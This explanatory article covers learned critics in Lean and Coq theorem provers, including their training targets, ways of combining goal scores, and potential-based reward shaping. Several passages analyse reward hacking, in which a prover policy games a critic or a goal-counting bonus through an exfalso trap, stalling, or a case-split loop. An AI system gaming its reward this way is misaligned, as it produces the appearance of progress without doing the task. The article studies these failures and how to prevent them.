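# Learned progress critics as step rewards in formal theorem proving

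## Proof states, step-by-step provers and learned critics

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer program, called a proof assistant, to check every step. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm difficult results, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or cryptographic code meets its specification. Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so researchers train machine-learning models, known as provers, to do it.

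Proof assistants give reliable feedback, which the survey *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) counts as a critical advantage for training because advanced mathematics in ordinary language has no simple checker. But the result that matters, whether the whole proof passes, comes late. A progress critic is a learned model that scores an unfinished proof by its estimated chance of completion or its estimated distance from completion. Researchers can use that score to steer a search for proofs or to reward the prover along the way. If they use it as a reward, the prover may get better at reaching unfinished proofs that the critic scores too highly without getting better at finishing them.

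### One proof, tactic by tactic

Lean defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number: m + 0 is m, and m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. This makes n + 0 = n true by definition, but proving even a statement as simple as 0 + n = n for every natural number n requires induction, as *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the Lean project's textbook, points out.

The user, or the prover, issues tactics, commands that transform the current goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. The proof state is the list of all open goals. Lean displays the hypotheses to the left of the symbol ⊢ and the statement to the right. The proof below follows Lovett Software's *Addition World*, a beginner's tutorial, with "n + 1" in place of the tutorial's "succ n".

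| Tactic | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `n : Nat ⊢ 0 + n = n` |
| `induction n`, naming the new hypothesis `ih` | `⊢ 0 + 0 = 0` and `n : Nat, ih : 0 + n = n ⊢ 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1` |
| `rfl` | `n : Nat, ih : 0 + n = n ⊢ 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1` |
| `rw [add_succ]` | `n : Nat, ih : 0 + n = n ⊢ (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1` |
| `rw [ih]` | no goals left |

Induction splits the problem into a base case and an inductive step, and the step comes with the hypothesis `ih` that the claim holds for n. The tactic `rfl` closes a goal whose two sides are equal by definition, which proves the base case. In the inductive step, `rw` rewrites the goal with a known equation, first the definition of addition and then `ih`. Both sides are then n + 1, and Lean closes the goal automatically.

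In a step-by-step prover, a model called the prover policy reads the proof state and proposes a tactic, Lean runs it, and the policy reads the new state. A whole-proof prover writes the entire script, then checks it with Lean. Whole-proof systems built on large language models now score higher. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, report 50.8% for their small open step-by-step prover on the test portion of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems, and cite 99.6% for the language-model system Seed-Prover. They consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete at equal compute, and suspect that the strongest approach may combine the two. Critics are used mostly in step-by-step provers. Ju and Dong trace them from Holophrasm, an early neural prover with a separate network for estimating provability, to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, where one network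 of 3 billion parameters outputs both tactics and value estimates.

### Legal steps and useful steps

According to the Lean language reference, when a tactic succeeds, proving the new subgoals will prove the goal they replaced. But the new subgoals may not be provable, even if the old goal was.

Limperg and From (2023) designed *Aesop*, a search tool for Lean, to distinguish "unsafe" rules, which can turn a provable goal into unprovable subgoals. A standard example is proving "P or Q" by choosing to prove P. If the goal is "n = 0 or 0 < n", choosing the left side is legal but leaves n = 0, which is false for every n except 0.

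The tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with `False`, as Lean's tactic reference documents. This is legal because everything follows from a falsehood, and it is useful when the hypotheses contradict each other. At the start of the proof above, though, the only thing to the left of the ⊢ is a number n, so no proof of `False` exists. If the policy applies `exfalso` there, Lean raises no error, but the policy is now in an unprovable state, meaning a state reached by legal tactics in which at least one goal does not follow from its hypotheses.

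Other legal steps do less damage. Just before the end of the proof, the policy could apply `ih` backwards, replacing each n with 0 + n. The goal would grow to (0 + (0 + n)) + 1 = (0 + n) + 1, which is still true and provable but further from done. *Functional Programming in Lean*, another of the Lean project's books, describes the same mistake in a nearly identical proof. Provers often make moves of this kind. In one representative run, Kripner and Straka discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the path from the original theorem.

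A human reader can see that `n : Nat ⊢ False` can't be proved. No program can decide this for every state, because provability in a system as rich as Lean's is undecidable. A prover therefore has to estimate whether it is making progress.

### Rewards, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. At each step the model sees a state s and picks an action a according to its policy π, a rule that assigns a probability to each action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward r. In step-by-step proving the state is the proof state, the action is a tactic, and the proof assistant supplies the environment. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards,

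G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy so that its expected return goes up. The value function V^π(s) is the return to expect, on average, from starting in state s and following π from there.

The simplest reward for a prover is an outcome reward, such as 1 if the proof assistant accepts the finished proof and 0 if it does not. Without discounting, the value of a proof state is then the probability that the current policy will complete the proof from there. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) interprets value this way. In its idealised picture, the value rises along an error-free proof until it reaches 1, and drops to zero at the first tactic for which Lean reports an error. An ill-judged `exfalso` also drops the value to zero, but Lean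 reports no error.

The value depends on both the state and the policy. If a policy never proposes the one tactic that a state requires, the state has a value of zero for that policy, even if a mathematician would find it easy. A critic is trained on data to estimate some version of V. Some critics predict the chance of success, and others predict the number of steps remaining.

Training on the outcome reward alone is difficult because the reward is sparse. A policy that picks a workable tactic half the time will prove a theorem that needs ten tactics in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The other attempts all earn zero, whether they went wrong at the first tactic or the tenth, so a batch of failures gives the learning algorithm no way to tell which attempts were better. Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), who built the Coq prover *QEDCartographer*, write that in practice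 the agent "simply does not get rewards" and never updates its policy.

Success is also an imprecise signal, since it credits every tactic in the proof, including pointless ones, which are common. Kripner and Straka's simplification routine shortened 59% of the multi-tactic proofs their prover found in a representative run.

Developers have several ways around sparsity. They usually start by training the policy on human proofs, so that it succeeds sometimes from the outset, and they can pick practice theorems near the edge of its ability. They can also add a shaping reward, an extra payment at intermediate steps meant to speed up learning. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) includes a hand-written example based on counting goals. If a tactic takes the number of open goals from g to g′, it earns

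max(0, 1 − g′/g).

In the proof of 0 + n = n, `induction n` turns one goal into two and receives no bonus, even though it contains the whole idea of the proof. Then `rfl` receives 0.5, the rewrite with `add_succ` receives nothing, and the final rewrite receives 1. The system gives this bonus only when the complete proof succeeds, so dead ends never receive it, which limits the harm. But this also means the bonus does little to make rewards less sparse, because all failed attempts still receive the same failure reward.

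A bonus that failed attempts can earn would help more, but it could also reward the wrong behaviour. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for simplifying its goal might learn to run only `exfalso`, which changes the goal to `False`, about as simple as a goal gets. An agent punished for errors might settle on `simpl`, a Coq tactic that cannot fail and often achieves nothing. They present both cases as hypothetical, but the reasoning is convincing, since simpler goals and fewer errors usually accompany progress but can also occur without it.

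A learned critic may do better than a hand-written rule because it takes the entire proof state as input. It may have learned, for example, that a goal of `False` cannot be proved when the hypotheses contain no contradiction. Its score is still an estimate, and it will score some states as closer to completion than they are. How much these errors matter depends largely on how the score is used.

### Three jobs for a critic

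**Ranking states in a search.** A prover can keep a tree of the proof states it has reached and choose which to extend next. Critic-guided search extends the states with the best scores first. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues illustrate this with n + 0 = n, the mirror image of the example above and the version that needs induction in Coq. Their critic estimates how many steps remain, and the search adds the steps already taken to estimate the total proof length.

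At the start, the tactic `intros` has an estimated total of 4.0 and `induction n` has 6.0, so the search follows `intros`. Its continuations have estimated totals of 6.1, 7.2 and 7.6, all above 6.0, so the search goes back to `induction n` and finds a proof three tactics later.

The critic got the opening choice wrong. It overrated the state after `intros`, from which this prover's tactic model never proposes the induction it needs, and it estimated six steps for a route that takes four. These errors did little harm because the better state was still in the queue, so the search made only one detour. A worse critic could waste the entire search budget, but the search itself would not change the policy's parameters.

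**Reducing the variance of policy updates.** Here the critic works inside the learning algorithm. A basic policy-gradient method makes a tactic more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Returns are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, typically the critic's score of the state in which the policy chose the tactic. The update is then proportional to

(G_t − V(s_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

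where the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes tactic a_t more likely. If the critic gives a state a 90% chance of success, a success there counts for only 0.1 and a failure for −0.9. The policy learns from surprises.

A baseline that depends only on the state cancels out of the average update, because the probabilities of all the tactics must sum to one. An inaccurate critic used this way therefore makes learning noisier without pulling the policy towards the states it overrates. But many algorithms cut the return short and replace the remaining rewards with the critic's score of a later state. The critic's errors then affect which tactics the policy learns to favour.

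The critic's score can be used as part of the prover's reward for reaching intermediate proof states. The simplest scheme adds the score of each state the policy reaches. Potential-based shaping instead adds the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

Suppose a critic gives 0.3 to the opening state of `0 + n = n` and 0.4 to the pair of goals that induction produces, but mistakenly gives 0.8 to a bare `False`. If the step reward is the rise in score, `induction n` gets 0.1 and `exfalso` gets 0.5. A policy that rarely finishes proofs gets little other reward at first, so it will become more inclined to run `exfalso`. Because training changes the policy's parameters, this tendency can carry over to other theorems. The policy then visits more states of that kind, perhaps ones unlike anything in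 the critic's training data. This distribution shift matters because a critic's scores are least reliable where it had the fewest training examples.

The worrying question is whether, in real provers, a policy rewarded by a critic learns to reach states the critic overrates instead of states closer to a real proof. A competent critic would probably not overrate `False`, so the cases of interest are subtler. The answer may depend on the reward formula, how often the policy also earns the outcome reward, and whether the critic keeps learning from the policy's failures.

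A critic that overrates proof states doesn't cause Lean to accept false theorems. The proof must still end with no goals open, or Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks completed proofs, will reject it. According to Lean's language reference, even a bug in a tactic should at worst cause a confusing error message. This guarantee covers the finished proof but not every tool used to produce it. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, a program for sending commands to Lean interactively, accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every proof their system finds as standalone Lean code and verify it again.

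Poor rewards can limit what a prover learns and waste the compute used to train it. Kripner and Straka's reinforcement learning took 45 hours for 100 training steps, on a machine with eight GPUs and two further nodes to run Lean. Their project used little compute compared with AlphaProof, which they estimate used more than ten thousand times as much as their whole system.

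## What the critics are trained to predict

Whether a critic overrates a proof state depends partly on its training target. A critic trained to predict the chance of success may rank a state differently from one trained to predict the number of steps remaining, because a state can have a good chance of success and still be many steps from a finished proof.

Such estimators are older than today's language-model provers. *Monte Carlo Connection Prover* (Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2016) scored a state by how often earlier searches had proved the logical pieces it contains. The Coq learning environment GamePad included a similar task in 2019, and *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists GamePad among its forerunners.

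### A small search tree

Suppose a prover searches for a proof of 0 + n = n and stops when it finds one. Its search tree might look like this, where `ih` marks goals that have an induction hypothesis.

```
⊢ 0 + n = n
├─ induction n → ⊢ 0 + 0 = 0  and  ih ⊢ 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1
│   └─ rfl → ih ⊢ 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1
│       └─ rw [add_succ] → ih ⊢ (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1
│           └─ rw [ih] → no goals
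├─ cases n → ⊢ 0 + 0 = 0  and  ⊢ 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1
│   └─ rfl → ⊢ 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1     (still open when the search stopped)
└─ exfalso → ⊢ False                    (every tactic tried here failed)
```

The first branch is the finished proof. The tactic `cases n` splits the problem into zero and successor cases, as induction does, but supplies no induction hypothesis. The goal it leaves is provable, but the search had not yet found a proof. Only the `False` goal is unprovable.

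### Solved or unsolved

The simplest label records whether the search finished a proof from the state. In *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on this label for Tencent's Lean prover and called it a process reward model. They ran a search on each theorem and labeled a state +1 if it could reach a complete proof and −1 otherwise. In the tree above, every state on the induction path gets +1, while `False` and both states under `cases n` get −1.

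The critic outputs a number v, and training minimises the average of (v − label)². If a fraction p of the states that look alike to the critic carry the label +1, that average is

p(v − 1)² + (1 − p)(v + 1)²,

which is smallest at v = 2p − 1. A score of 0 therefore means even odds, and 0.5 means three in four. These are the odds that one particular prover finishes, in a search that the previous round's critic guided. If that earlier critic wrongly ranked a state low, the search may never have extended it, and the state then gets a −1 that seems to confirm the mistake.

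*Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (Gauthier, 2021), which used the proof assistant HOL4, labelled single goals instead of whole states. Proved goals were positive examples and all others negative. In the `cases` branch, `0 + 0 = 0` would therefore count as positive even though the branch around it never finished. Gauthier took examples only from successful searches, which yielded 34,021 positives and 154,388 negatives. A successful search stops when it finds a proof, so many of the negatives are probably goals that the prover was still working on. However, Gauthier kept only the most visited negatives from each search, up to 600, which favours goals that had received some effort.

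Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, treat interrupted goals more carefully. They call a goal solved if some tactic closes it or leads only to solved goals. They call it invalid if every tactic the policy sampled either failed to run or led to an invalid goal. They call all other goals unsolved.

Solved goals get a target of 1 and invalid goals a target of 0. For an unsolved goal that the search visited often enough, the target is the search's own estimate, W/N, for the tactic it currently favours. N is the number of times the search has passed through that tactic, and W is the sum of the chances of success it estimated further down on each pass.

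Say the search passed four times through its top-ranked tactic at the open goal under `cases n`, and the estimates were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The soft target is then 1.2/4 = 0.3. The hard target, which Lample and colleagues also tried, would be 0, the same as for the goal `False`. Soft targets did at least as well as hard ones on every benchmark in their comparison.

The critic itself is a language model restricted to two output tokens, one for provable and one for unprovable. If it gives the first a probability q and the target is c, the cross-entropy loss is

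−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q),

with its minimum at q = c. A target of 0.3 thus teaches the critic to answer 0.3.

But the 0.3 is itself an average of the critic's scores for states further down the branch. Solved and invalid goals add outside information because the proof assistant has run the tactics, while the soft target for an open goal mostly passes the critic's existing estimates up the tree. If the critic overrates the states below, the target above them will also be too high.

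### Counting the steps that remain

A solved-or-unsolved label is the same for the start of the induction proof and the state one tactic from its end. George and colleagues wanted a measure of progress, so they trained their critic to predict the number of steps remaining. They ran ReProver, an existing Lean prover, on theorems from Lean's mathematical library Mathlib and from a large problem collection. When it found several proofs of a theorem, they kept the shortest. They then labelled each state in the proof with the number of steps remaining. In the example, the labels run 4, 3, 2, 1 from the start. The states under `cases n` and `exfalso` are not part of a proof, so they don't appear in the data.

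Most of the proofs were very short, averaging 2.47 steps, so a critic trained on them could have done well by always guessing a small number. George and colleagues therefore sampled by length, keeping 1% of the proofs with one to five steps, 30% of those with six to ten, 50% with eleven to fifteen, 70% with sixteen to twenty, and all the longer ones. This raised the average to 10.1 steps.

The critic now has enough long proofs to learn from, but they are far more common in its training data than in an ordinary search. George and colleagues train with squared error, which favours predicting the average label. When a state leaves the distance unclear, this critic will probably overestimate the number of steps remaining.

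An exact count is hard to predict for a complicated state, so Li and colleagues' second critic narrows the number down by halves. For distances from 1 to 8, it first chooses between 1–4 and 5–8, then picks a pair of numbers, then the number itself. Each choice is written as a position, so 6 becomes (2, 3, 6): the second half, the third quarter, the sixth number. The full system covers distances up to 64 and records anything longer as 64. Li and colleagues describe this as an eight-level tree, though by the count in their own small example seven levels are enough. To rank two states, the search compares their first positions and moves on to the next only if there is a tie.

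Broad ranges are easier to predict than exact numbers, and nearby distances usually share their first few positions. Some adjacent distances share none, such as 4, which is (1, 2, 4), and 5, which is (2, 3, 5). The same happens at 32 and 33 in the full system. A critic that puts a 33-step state in the lower half will rank it ahead of every state it puts in the upper half, however good its later choices are.

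Sanchez-Stern and colleagues turn the step count into a value between 0 and 1. A goal that needs k more tactics has the value

V = γ^k,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a goal one tactic from done is worth 0.9 and the start of the example proof is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The formula squeezes long distances together. One extra step costs 0.09 when the proof is one step from its end, but only about 0.012 when it is twenty steps away. A critic trained on these values has little reason to get long distances right, whereas squared error on raw step counts penalises large misses on long proofs most.

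They first trained on human proofs, where the length of each goal's proof gives the label directly. They chose their data in the opposite way from George and colleagues. They dropped goals with one- or two-tactic proofs because these had not helped, and goals that took six or more tactics to save time. After this and other filtering, 15,005 goals remained.

Reinforcement learning then updates the values with a rule that looks one tactic ahead:

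V′(s) = max over tactics a of γ × (product of V over the goals that a produces).

Taking a maximum over estimates tends to select the ones that are too high. At the start of the example, `induction n` has a value of 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656. If the critic wrongly gives `False` a value of 0.8, then `exfalso` has a value of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. This is now the maximum, so the target for the start rises to 0.72.

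Sanchez-Stern and colleagues use two safeguards against this. They mix in fixed targets taken from the shortest proof known for each goal, and they set a goal's target to 0 when every tactic the prover suggests produces an error. The second would correct the score for `False` in this tree. If a tactic such as `simpl` ran there without an error but changed nothing, the new target would instead be 0.9 times the old value, and the score would fall towards zero more slowly.

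Some critics predict the depth of the remaining proof instead of the total work. Kripner and Straka train theirs to predict the negative depth of the remaining proof tree, so only the longest branch counts. Their first labels come from 258,000 proof steps in Mathlib. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an open Lean prover that also follows AlphaProof's design, counts one unit per tactic and, where a proof branches, passes up only the count from the hardest branch. Its critic predicts which of 32 bins the remaining count falls into and is trained with a cross-entropy loss.

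In the example, the base case has depth 1 and the inductive step has depth 2. The state after `induction n` therefore has depth 2, although three tactics remain. Closing the base case leaves the depth at 2.

The table shows the labels for the whole tree, with distances up to 8 for the range positions and γ = 0.9. When a state has two goals, its soft target is the product of the two goals' targets. A dash means that the method gives the state no label.

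| State | Solved? | Soft target | Steps left | Range positions | Discounted value | Depth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | +1 | 1 | 4 | (1, 2, 4) | 0.656 | 3 |
| after `induction n` | +1 | 1 | 3 | (1, 2, 3) | 0.729 | 2 |
| then `rfl` | +1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1, 2) | 0.81 | 2 |
| then `rw [add_succ]` | +1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| after `cases n` | −1 | 0.3 | – | – | critic's estimate | – |
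| then `rfl` | −1 | 0.3 | – | – | critic's estimate | – |
| after `exfalso` | −1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |

The number of steps in a proof depends partly on how its tactics are written. Lean accepts `rw [add_succ, ih]` as a single tactic, which would cut the example proof from four steps to three without changing the argument. Kripner and Straka split such combined rewrites before counting steps. Wang and colleagues found that their prover's proofs got shorter during training partly because it did more with each tactic, so a falling step count only partly reflects better mathematics.

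### Comparing states in pairs

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, don't give states numerical labels. They show the critic two states and train it to score one above the other, much as developers of chatbots train reward models on human preferences. The usual loss for this is

−log σ(V(better) − V(worse)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability.

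They build the pairs from successful proofs in two ways. A path pair consists of two states on the same proof, and the later one is preferred. The induction path has five states, counting the finished one, so it yields ten path pairs. A sibling pair consists of a state on the proof and another child of the same parent that did not lead to a proof, and the state on the proof is preferred. The example has two sibling pairs. The preferred state in both is the one after `induction n`, which is paired once with the state after `cases n` and once with `False`.

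Wu and colleagues justify the sibling pairs by saying that a proof could always go from the sibling to the successful state and then to the end. This is true if the prover can undo the tactic that led to the sibling, but it can't get back from `False`. The pair is still in the right order in that case, but the justification treats a state from which the proof can't be finished as one that only makes the proof longer.

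No training pair compares `False` with the start. A critic could therefore score the start 0, `False` 1 and the state after `induction n` 2, and still satisfy every training pair that involves those three states. If the prover's reward were the rise in score, `exfalso` would then earn a reward of 1. The pairs from this tree show only that `exfalso` was worse than the right move, not that it was worse than leaving the state unchanged, though pairs from other theorems may teach the critic better.

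The scores also have no fixed zero. Each pair comes from a single theorem's search, so adding 5 to every score for one theorem would leave the loss unchanged. Wu and colleagues nonetheless use the critic to compare unproved theorems with each other, and continue searching only on the highest-scoring half. The loss does not train the critic to make this comparison, so any ability to do so must come from generalisation.

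### Combining the scores of several goals

A proof is complete only when every goal is proved, so a critic that scores goals one at a time needs a rule for combining the scores. George and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues instead give the critic the whole proof state, so it must learn how to combine the goals itself.

Lample and colleagues multiply the estimated chances of proving each goal, as Gauthier did before them. This is correct if success on one goal is independent of success on another. Usually it isn't, because goals from the same theorem often need the same lemma, which makes the chance of proving both higher than the product. That chance can never exceed the chance of proving the harder goal alone, so the plausible range runs from the product to the minimum.

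Multiplying discounted values adds the steps they represent. The two goals after `induction n` are worth 0.9 and 0.81, and their product, 0.729, is 0.9³, the value of three remaining steps. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao et al., 2026) adds costs directly. It breaks a theorem into lemmas, sums the costs of all the lemmas each plan needs, and takes the cheapest plan. Its estimates come from a language model that reads the goal and picks one of seven price ranges, not from a critic trained on tactic-level labels.

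Kripner and Straka, and Wang and colleagues, set the critic's target by the hardest goal. This suits a prover that can work on goals in parallel, and it directs attention to the goal most likely to make the proof attempt fail. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another Lean prover, whose search picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the states it produces.

One state might have two easy goals, while another has a single hard goal. Each easy goal needs three steps in a row and has an 80% chance of success. The hard goal needs five and has a 70% chance.

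| Rule | Two easy goals | One hard goal | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steps | 6 | 5 | one hard goal |
| Product of discounted values | 0.531 | 0.590 | one hard goal |
| Greatest depth | 3 | 5 | two easy goals |
| Product of chances | 0.64 | 0.70 | one hard goal |
| Lowest chance | 0.80 | 0.70 | two easy goals |

The order depends on the numbers as well as the rule. If the hard goal's chance fell below 64%, the product would also rank the two easy goals higher. But the rules can rank states differently even when every individual estimate is correct, so policies rewarded under different rules would learn different habits.

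Under the discounted product, a tactic that adds a trivial side goal, provable in one step, multiplies the state's value by 0.9, and proving that goal only restores the earlier value. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues point out that the prover therefore can't gain by creating and proving pointless goals. When only the hardest goal counts, adding or proving an easy side goal doesn't change the score. The prover gains nothing by creating one, but it also gets no credit for proving easy goals that the proof needs.

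Färber and colleagues found that the product of the goals' scores was very often 0, because one badly rated goal could ruin the score of an otherwise promising state. They tried the minimum and the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means instead. Of these, the arithmetic mean is risky because it can make a hopeless state look half finished. If one goal is certain and the other is false, their scores of 1 and 0 average to 0.5.

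Scoring goals separately can also fail when they share an unknown. To prove 5 ≤ 3 by transitivity, a prover would need some number m with 5 ≤ m and m ≤ 3. Each goal is easy by itself, but no m satisfies both, so scoring them separately would give a false statement a nearly perfect score. Lample and colleagues, Kripner and Straka, and Wang and colleagues all keep goals together while they share an unknown.

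### Unsolved, unprovable and unseen

Most of these labels don't distinguish a state that the prover failed to solve from one that is unprovable. Under Li and colleagues' labels, the true goal left by `cases n` and the unprovable `False` both get −1. Even the "invalid" status that Lample and colleagues use means only that the sampled tactics failed.

Wu and colleagues' results illustrate how mixed the unsolved group can be. Their earlier prover had found proofs for 7,909 of about 82,000 statements that a model had translated into Lean. Their newer one brought the total to 10,880 and proved the negations of another 3,195. The statements the earlier prover left unsolved therefore included at least 2,971 true ones and 3,195 false ones. A further 68,200 remained open after about 21,000 CPU-days of search. Machine-translated statements are probably false more often than the goals inside a proof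 attempt, so the proportions may differ for those goals, but the researchers could infer little about whether a statement was provable from the fact that it was unsolved.

Proving the negation is one way to get a reliable zero. *Aristotle* describes doing this during the search, by adding the negation of each single goal as another goal the prover can work on. The negation of `n : Nat ⊢ False` is easy to prove, since any number serves as a counterexample. But this approach takes search time, and many unprovable states will be harder to refute.

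Step counts also depend on the prover. Lean's `omega` tactic, which handles simple arithmetic, proves 0 + n = n in one step, so a prover that can use it is no closer to finishing after `induction n` than at the start. The labels in the table show progress after `induction n`, from four steps remaining to three, because they describe the proof that one prover found. Larger search budgets and better policies also change the labels, so a critic trained on older searches may underrate states that the current prover can solve easily.

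Critics trained only on successful proofs have a different weakness, because their training data contain no dead ends. This is true of George and colleagues' data, Wang and colleagues' data, which come from verified proofs, and the Mathlib proofs and stored successes that Kripner and Straka use. Li and colleagues don't describe a distance label for states without a proof. Gauthier had rejected human-written proofs as training data because they contain no negative examples.

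A discounted value that covered every state would have two parts:

V(s) = P(the prover finishes from s) × (average of γ^k over the attempts that finish).

A critic trained on data from successful proofs can learn only the second part. Those proofs do contain `False` goals, from proofs by contradiction, but always with hypotheses that contradict each other, and often close to the end. The critic could therefore learn that a `False` goal means the proof is nearly done. For `n : Nat ⊢ False` the first part is zero, but the critic could not have learned that from its training data.

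## What theory says about paying a prover by a critic's score

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential-based shaping, one way of turning scores into rewards, leaves the best policies unchanged however wrong the scores are. A critic that gives a high score to an unprovable goal such as `n : Nat ⊢ False` therefore doesn't necessarily lead the prover there. However, a training setup can easily violate the conditions of the proof.

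### The shaping theorem

Let Φ(s) be the critic's score of proof state s, and suppose for now that the critic never changes. Whenever a tactic takes the prover from s to s′, potential-based shaping adds this to the ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The prover earns reward when the score rises and pays it back when the score falls. With γ = 1, an attempt of three tactics collects

(Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + (Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) = Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0).

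The sum telescopes, meaning that each score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes this out for an attempt of N steps and any discount. If the ordinary return is U, the return with shaping is

U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

If the potential of the final state, Φ(s_N), is zero, the return of every attempt at the theorem falls by the same amount, Φ(s_0), whichever tactics the prover chose. This can't change which policy has the highest average return.

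In the earlier example, the critic scores the start of `0 + n = n` at 0.3 and a bare `False` at 0.8. The tactic `exfalso` still earns 0.5, but the prover now loses 0.8 when the attempt ends, for a total of −0.3. A completed induction proof also gets −0.3 from shaping, plus 1 for the outcome. If the critic scored `False` at 1,000 instead, both totals would stay the same.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) notes that shaping lowers every policy's value in state s by Φ(s), so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Klassen also explains why an accurate critic is still useful. If Φ equalled the best policy's value in every state, the best achievable shaped return would be zero everywhere, and a learner could pick good actions without looking far ahead.

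The discount in the formula has to match the one the training algorithm uses. If the algorithm discounts by 0.9 per step but the reward is the plain rise in score, a prover can gain by delaying a loss. For example, its score could rise from 0.3 to 0.9 now, for a reward of 0.6, and fall to 0 twenty steps later, when discounting has reduced the 0.9 penalty to about 0.11.

### Attempts that run out of time

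Most attempts at a hard theorem end because the prover hits a limit on steps or time. Grześ shows that the final potential must be zero in these attempts too, even if the same state keeps its usual score in attempts that continue.

Suppose the discount is 1 and the critic scores the starting state 0.3. An honest route finishes the proof 20% of the time, with a final score of 1 and an outcome reward of 1. Otherwise it times out in a state that scores 0.4. A trap always times out in a state that scores 0.9.

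| | Honest, proof found | Honest, timed out | Honest, average | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End scores kept | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| End potentials set to zero | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

Keeping the end scores gives the trap the higher return, and no amount of further training would correct this. Setting the end potentials to zero makes the honest route's return higher by 0.20, which is exactly its advantage in success rate.

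Even if the developer keeps the end scores, the honest route would earn more than the trap if it succeeded more than about 31% of the time, or if the developer multiplied the shaping reward by less than about 0.53. A critic's mistakes are therefore most dangerous on theorems the prover rarely proves, which are also the theorems where developers most want extra reward.

The shaping reward for the last tactic must subtract the whole score of the state before it. Leaving that reward out doesn't fix the problem, because the prover can still collect the misleading gain one step before the end. Grześ had suggested leaving it out in earlier work, then pointed out this flaw.

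### Rewards that pay for going in circles

Some reward formulas encourage the wrong behaviour even if the critic is accurate. Suppose the prover receives the critic's raw score for every state it reaches, plus 1 for completing the proof. A four-tactic proof through states scoring 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gets a total of 3.8. Twenty pointless tactics that keep the score at 0.4 get 8. The prover therefore receives more reward for stalling than for finishing, even if 0.4 is an accurate estimate of the chance of success.

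Rewarding gains in the critic's score without penalising losses has a similar flaw. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The goal-counting bonus, max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before), can produce the same behaviour in a prover. A prover with one goal can split it into two cases on a statement already known to be true, such as `True`. The split earns 0, because the bonus is never negative. The case that assumes `True` is false is contradictory, so the prover closes it at once and earns 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The prover is then back at its original goal with a useless extra hypothesis.

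Ten rounds of this loop earn a reward of 5, while proving the goal outright earns 1. The loop works even from `n : Nat ⊢ False`, where no proof exists. A filter that discards only exact repeats of earlier states would miss it, because each round adds a hypothesis. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* gives its bonus only for complete proofs, so a failed attempt can't earn it this way. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive. If the potential is minus the number of open goals, the split lowers the reward by 1 and closing the extra case adds the 1 back.

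### A critic that changes during training

Developers often retrain the critic as the prover improves, so Φ is no longer a fixed function. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the algorithm uses each state's score at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the prover arrived at s and s′. The scores still cancel, because the prover pays back exactly what it received. The critic does not even have to settle down, and Devlin and Kudenko chose potentials that change at random forever for their demonstrations.

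The guarantee fails if the critic is updated during an attempt and the software rescores both states at every step. Suppose a state scores 0.5 when the prover arrives, and an update lowers its score to 0.4 before the prover leaves. The prover gains 0.5 on arrival but only 0.4 is subtracted when it leaves, so it keeps an extra 0.1. Updating the critic only between attempts avoids this, but causes another problem if the algorithm reuses old attempts. If the starting state scored 0.3 in an earlier round and scores 0.6 now, new attempts have 0.3 more subtracted from their total reward than old ones, and comparing the totals would favour the old attempts regardless of what happened in them.

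Devlin and Kudenko's proof uses infinite, discounted sequences of states, in which the final term shrinks to zero. A real attempt is finite, so its final state still needs a potential of zero.

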